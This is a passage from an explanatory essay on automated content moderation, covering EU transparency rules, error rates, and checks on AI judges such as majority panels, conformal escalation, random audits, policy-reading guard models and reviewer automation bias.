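- Article 20 requires most platforms, except small ones, to let users complain about moderation decisions. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means.

The Act therefore allows an automated judge to make the first decision alone. It requires human involvement only when somebody complains, and in 2020 people complained about fewer than 3% of YouTube's removals. Article 20 also doesn't specify how closely staff must review a complaint. Approving a program's recommendations in bulk would be hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose, but an outsider would have trouble detecting it.

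Platforms must also send an entry to a public EU database for each moderation decision that restricts a user's content or account. Since July 2025, they have had to use a common template for their periodic reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) is the first systematic check of the new reports, which cover the second half of 2025. It compares the reports of eight large social media platforms with 630 million entries in the database.

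All eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some gave contradictory information in their reports and in the database. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days and had a median delay of 31 days, while YouTube usually took one day. But YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. That figure is 65% too high even after counting every business and foreign tourist in the country.

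Earlier studies cited by Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook, Instagram and X described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but did not label the corresponding actions as fully automated in their database entries. An error rate for automated decisions is hard to interpret if a platform is inconsistent about which decisions were automated. Meta also acknowledges in its *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), which predates the new template, that it could not always provide figures for Instagram alone.

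A common template also can't make error rates comparable if platforms count errors differently. The published figures already include several kinds of rate:

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, third quarter of 2025 | Wrongful removals / all content | under 0.1% |
| Facebook, mid-2026 | Wrongful removals in a checked sample / removals in that sample | about 9% |
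| YouTube, second quarter of 2020 | Reinstated videos / removed videos | 1.4% |
| YouTube, second quarter of 2020 | Reinstated videos / appeals | about 50% |

YouTube's 1.4% and Facebook's 9% can't be compared directly, because YouTube's figure includes only mistakes that users successfully appealed, while Facebook's comes from reviewers who checked a sample of removals whether or not anyone had complained. If one in ten wrongly removed videos led to a successful appeal, YouTube's real error rate would have been 14%.

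The breakdown by language should help most in showing differences that averages hide. Meta's precision figures can't show them because each is a single worldwide estimate for one app. But Article 42 covers only the EU's 24 official languages. These don't include Arabic and Turkish, which millions of people in the EU speak, so a platform could comply fully without disclosing how often its automated judge is wrong in either language.

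## Which checks catch the judge's mistakes?

An operator who wants fewer wrong verdicts has to add a check, because publishing an error rate doesn't correct any of them. The available checks catch different mistakes and require very different amounts of resources.

### Panels of judges

An operator can get a second opinion without hiring anyone by asking several judges and following the majority. Suppose that three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

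0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three judges are each 80% accurate and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote makes about half as many mistakes as one judge and costs three times as much. But if all three are wrong about the same items, the majority is wrong about them too, and accuracy stays at 80%.

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself, so it overrated models weaker than itself. In *Do Large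 Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

A judge of harm often has only two possible answers, so what counts is whether the judges fail on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 people supplied the right answer. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' mistakes, then k judges are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

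k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. With that much overlap, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Relation between two sentences, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
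| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Choosing one model from each developer didn't help, and asking the models to reason step by step made their mistakes overlap more. The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair, since an operator learns which judge is best only by checking them all against human labels. But even when judges make mistakes independently, weaker ones can make a panel less accurate than its best member. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 86.8% of the time. An operator with a limited budget may therefore do better to spend it on human labels to find the best judge than on more judges.

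Only some of the items in the last task involved harm, and judges of harm sometimes disagree sharply. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that six judges of regulated advice agreed no more than chance would predict. A majority vote among them would usually have overruled Claude Haiku 4.5, whose verdicts arguably fit the prompt best. A panel also would not reliably catch harm written as a story. Eiras and colleagues tested four judges, and three of them missed more harm when it was written that way.

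A split vote is more useful for flagging an item for human review than for deciding it. In the first set of Kohli's sentences, the panel was right on 90.9% of the 319 items where it was unanimous and on 63.1% of the other 681. A person who decided every split item correctly would have cut the panel's mistakes from 280 to 29, but would have had to read 68% of the items. Ordinary posts would probably split the judges less often, because Kohli's items included many that people disagree about.

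### Choosing what to escalate

Few operators can afford to have people read 68% of everything, so they need a way to choose the posts most worth reviewing. The simplest is to escalate every post that scores close to the threshold, where the judge is least confident. Another is to run the judge several times with some randomness and escalate the posts on which its verdicts differ. Both methods miss confident mistakes, because a judge that has learned to treat "dykes" as an insult may flag the film critic's line on every run.

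Conformal prediction turns confidence into an escalation rule with a guaranteed average error rate. It works as follows:

1. People label a calibration set, say 999 comments that the judge has not trained on.
2. For each comment, the operator calculates 1 minus the probability that the judge gave to the human label. A high score means that the judge found the human label unlikely.
3. The operator sorts the n scores from low to high and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), where α is the error rate to allow. With n = 999 and α = 0.1, this is the 900th score. Suppose that it is 0.7.
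4. For each new comment, the judge keeps every label whose score is 0.7 or lower, which means every label with a probability of at least 30%.
5. If only one label remains, the judge decides. If both remain, a person does.

If a comment has a 74% probability of being toxic, the check keeps only the label "toxic", because the 26% probability of "not toxic" is too low. If the probability of "toxic" is 60%, the check keeps both labels and sends the comment to a person.

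The remaining labels will include the human one at least 90% of the time on average, however bad the judge is, because a bad judge escalates more comments. But the guarantee requires new comments to resemble the calibration set, so new slang can break it. And because the 90% is an average, the rate could be much lower for comments in a minority dialect. Errors are also more frequent among the automatic verdicts than overall. When both labels remain, the comment is escalated and always counts as a success, so if the judge escalates 30% of comments, all the errors fall on the other 70%. A 10% error rate overall then means that one automatic verdict in seven is wrong.

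In *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) tested a small toxicity classifier that escalated some comments to people. Its F1, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.72 for all comments and 0.80 for those it decided alone. It had misclassified about 41% of the comments it escalated, so more than half of the verdicts people reviewed were already right. Reviewing the escalated comments still caught errors at a much higher rate than reading comments at random would have.

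### Mistakes and contested cases

Escalating cases to human review can correct serious mistakes and let people decide cases on which people disagree. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) shows that one signal may not serve both purposes. The study used a commercial model to score 142,658 comments, each with a known share of raters who found it toxic. The model returns probabilities instead of text and costs $0.000025 per comment.

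The model's confidence did not help identify the quarter of comments that raters disagreed on most. The model was more uncertain about one of these comments than about another comment 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a random sample of ordinary comments, only 49% of raters on average had called a comment toxic when the model gave it a 97% probability of being toxic. A platform that sent only the model's uncertain cases to human review would therefore decide many contested ones automatically, including sarcastic and coded remarks. Yadav warns that a model can even be more confident where people disagree more, though in this data the correlation was close to zero (−0.04).

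A simple fix was to also ask the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult or a threat, and measure how uncertain its answers were. This raised the 46% to 75%. But it didn't help Perspective, whose confidence already reflected disagreement fairly well, and it did barely better than guessing on hate speech from another platform.

The result reversed when the aim was to reduce the penalty for mistakes. Yadav set a penalty of 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing an acceptable one, and 0.5 for asking a person. If p is the share of raters who call a comment toxic, the expected penalty is 5p for leaving it up and 1 − p for removing it. Asking a person lowers the penalty only if both are above 0.5, which happens when p is between 0.1 and 0.5. For a comment that divides raters evenly, the penalty for removal is 0.5, the same as for asking. With these penalties,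 the model's confidence was the better signal, and the six questions did hardly better than escalating at random.

Confidence did better partly by luck. The model overestimated toxicity, so when it scored a comment at 50%, about 24% of people would call that comment toxic. That happens to be close to 17%, the point at which leaving a comment up and removing it have the same expected harm. The advantage could disappear if the model were recalibrated or the harms were weighted differently. An operator with reliable probabilities can calculate the expected harm of each choice directly.

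Choosing these costs is also a value judgment, because they imply that a platform can remove an evenly contested comment without anyone reading it. Such comments might include many uses of reclaimed slurs. An operator who wants people to decide these cases has to escalate them because they are contested, and accept that the mistakes avoided won't offset the cost of review.

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) looked for contested cases in another way. They gave five copies of one language model different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a post and explained why. A program then measured how similar the five explanations were. Wawer and Chudziak expected posts to be most contested when the copies gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts.

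They tested this on 1,000 hate-speech items by trying to identify the quarter that human raters disagreed on most. In the table, a ranking score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Ranking score | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of reasons combined with agreement on the verdict | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on 200 labelled items | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Difference between the five explanations | 0.68 | 0.51 |
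| Variation in meaning across ten runs | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Split in the five votes | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Agreement among ten runs of one copy | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| One copy's stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.47 |

Escalating every item would give an F1 of about 0.40, so all of these signals help, and the combined one helps most without needing labels for training. Its lead is modest, with a correlation with human disagreement of 0.41 (margin of error 0.36 to 0.46), compared with 0.38 for simply measuring the difference between explanations. The advantage disappeared when all five copies had the same instructions, so it depends on their different priorities and not just on asking five times.

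Wawer and Chudziak suggest automating the cases in which the copies agree for similar reasons. But people disagreed more about those cases (0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1) than about cases in which the copies agreed for different reasons (0.34). There were only 41 of them, so the difference may be chance, but similar reasons could also come from an assumption that the copies share and many people reject. The method needs five model calls per post, and no professional moderators have tried it.

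*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compares four language models with human raters on four datasets, using scores from conformal prediction. The models were more uncertain when raters disagreed more, which is more encouraging than Yadav's result. But when models chose a label that no rater had chosen, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. If only low-confidence verdicts were sent to human review, many of these verdicts would stand.

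The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the much larger models that companies use. Some of the labels may also be less strange than they look, because three of the datasets had only five or six raters per item, and another rater might have agreed with the model. Such labels were rarest in the dataset with 32 raters per item. Lai and colleagues report that the models resembled young men from sub-Saharan Africa least. However, about 36 of these 169 raters were in the quarter closest to the models, and about 42 would be expected by chance, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

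### Random audits

A random audit can find confident mistakes, because it selects verdicts regardless of how sure the judge was. Suppose an operator draws 500 removed posts at random and mixes them with posts that the judge passed, so that reviewers can't tell which are which. If the reviewers find that 300 of the 500 removals were wrong, the error share is 60%, with a margin of

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.043

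or about 4 percentage points either way. The margin is practically the same whether the judge removed 100,000 posts or 100 million. At half a minute per post, reading the 500 takes about four hours, which is very cheap for evidence that a judge shouldn't remove posts on its own. Finding out where the mistakes are costs more. If the sample has only 50 posts in each of ten languages, the margin for one language is about 14 points.

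Misses are much more expensive to measure, because nearly everything a judge passes is acceptable. Suppose that reviewers read 3,000 passed posts and find nothing harmful. If the true share of harmful posts is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The operator can therefore conclude only that the share is probably below 0.1%. Among 10 million passed posts, that still allows for up to 10,000 harmful ones. Reading the sample takes 25 hours, and a bound ten times tighter would take 250. An operator can save some of this work by sampling more heavily from posts that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results accordingly. But harmful posts with very low scores, which the judge fails to recognise at all, remain expensive to find.

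An audit corrects only the posts in the sample. If 60% of 100,000 removals were wrong, reviewers who check 500 of them restore about 300 posts, and about 59,700 others stay down until the operator changes the threshold, retrains the judge or reviews all the removals. The operator can also use the measured error rates in the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate how much harmful content there is. Neither step reveals mistakes that the reviewers and the judge both make, so an audit of posts in Palestinian Arabic needs reviewers who understand that dialect.

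### Cheaper mistakes and separate thresholds

An operator can make each mistake less harmful instead of catching more of them. Putting a warning over a post does less damage than deleting it. Similarly, adding comments to flagged training text made a filter's low precision tolerable. If a site hides the film review behind a warning, readers can still open it, and the critic can see what happened and object. But the warning still marks her words as offensive. Warnings are also a poor response to threats or child abuse images, which do harm as long as anyone can open them.

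Setting a separate threshold for each language can correct for a judge that systematically scores one language higher. Suppose that 1% of acceptable English posts score above 0.7, but 5% of acceptable Arabic posts do. Raising the Arabic threshold until only 1% score above it would equalise the rate of wrongful removals, but the judge would then miss more Arabic hate. The operator needs labelled posts in every language to set these thresholds, and audits can supply them. No threshold helps if the judge can't tell hateful posts from acceptable ones, as Sabadin and colleagues found for Qwen3Guard on Hindi written in Latin letters.

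### Guard models that read a written policy

Some mistakes come from applying the wrong rule, such as an old definition of harm that makes no exception for reclaimed slurs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable guard models that take a written policy along with the content and return a verdict with reasoning. An operator can change the rule by editing the text, without collecting thousands of new examples. The critic's site could allow slurs that writers use for their own group, but the model would still need to know who wrote the review.

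OpenAI tested the models on several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model it is based on and 43.2% for GPT-5. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. For example, a judge that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would score about 48% if its mistakes were independent. On ToxicChat, the larger model had only one short policy to apply, and its F1 was 0.79.

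In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) made the policies more realistic. They wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations: one with about 16 separate rules, one with about 29 rules including exceptions and conditions, and one with about 33 rules in invented terminology. A model had to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke.

| Judge | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
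|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Here too, much of the fall comes from the strict scoring. A judge that was right about each of 29 rules 96.5% of the time would get all 29 right only 36% of the time, which is about GPT-5.5's score. The guard model's fall to 2% is too steep to explain in this way. It did much better when it judged one rule at a time with the relevant exceptions already attached, so its main difficulty was probably working out how the rules fit together. Judging this way requires about 29 verdicts per conversation instead of one. The reference labels also came from language models, by majority vote of three. Experts agreed with over 90% of a sample, but some of the judges' apparent mistakes could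 be errors in the labels that the three models shared.

*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model from researchers at the bank Capital One. To reduce the time spent reasoning, the model is trained to write out its reasoning only for policies that it predicts will be hard to apply. On policies it had not trained on, its F1 was 0.88 at 7.5 seconds per item. When the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model was moved from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest, its F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.78 and its time per item rose from 8.1 to 63 seconds. Gemma 4, a general Google model with no special training as a guard, scored 0.89 in 3.9 seconds. An operator should therefore compare any guard model with an ordinary one before adopting it.

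OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its models that reason from a written policy, and that these models are too slow to check everything on a large platform. For subjects such as self-harm, it first runs a small, fast classifier, then uses a slower model to apply the policy to only the items the classifier flagged. In some product launches, this kind of reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power. The second check mainly catches the classifier's false positives. If the classifier finds 95% of harmful items and the second model recognises 90% of those, together they find 85.5%, fewer than either would alone.

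### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Escalation works only if the reviewer disagrees with the judge when it is wrong. Suppose 100 escalated verdicts are wrong and a careful reviewer working alone would correct 80 of them. If she half the time accepts the displayed verdict without considering it, she corrects 40. The site's records will still show that a person approved the other 60.

Psychologists call this automation bias, and a heavy workload encourages it. If the judge is right in 95% of the cases a reviewer sees, she can be 95% accurate by approving every verdict. Her manager can't detect this by measuring how often she agrees with the judge, but can add posts with deliberately wrong verdicts to her queue and count how many she corrects. Hiding the judge's verdict until she has given her own keeps her review independent, though it makes the review slower.

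Showing the reviewer the judge's reasoning may not help. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. A fluent explanation that cites a nonexistent rule could persuade a hurried reviewer to approve a wrong verdict. If the reviewer's decisions later become training labels, as reviewers' decisions did at Meta, the next judge will be trained on the mistake as a human judgement.

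There are also too few reviewers. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that catching more than 80% of the hate in English tweets would mean reviewing 5.1 million tweets a day. At half a minute each, one person can read 840 in seven hours, so the job would take about 6,100 people every day. Reviewing one kind of harm in one language would therefore take more people than the 5,900 who moderate all of Meta's EU content. With a tenth of the 6,100 reviewers, an operator could either escalate a tenth as many tweets or allow three seconds for each, which is too little time for a reviewer to do much besides accept the judge's verdict.
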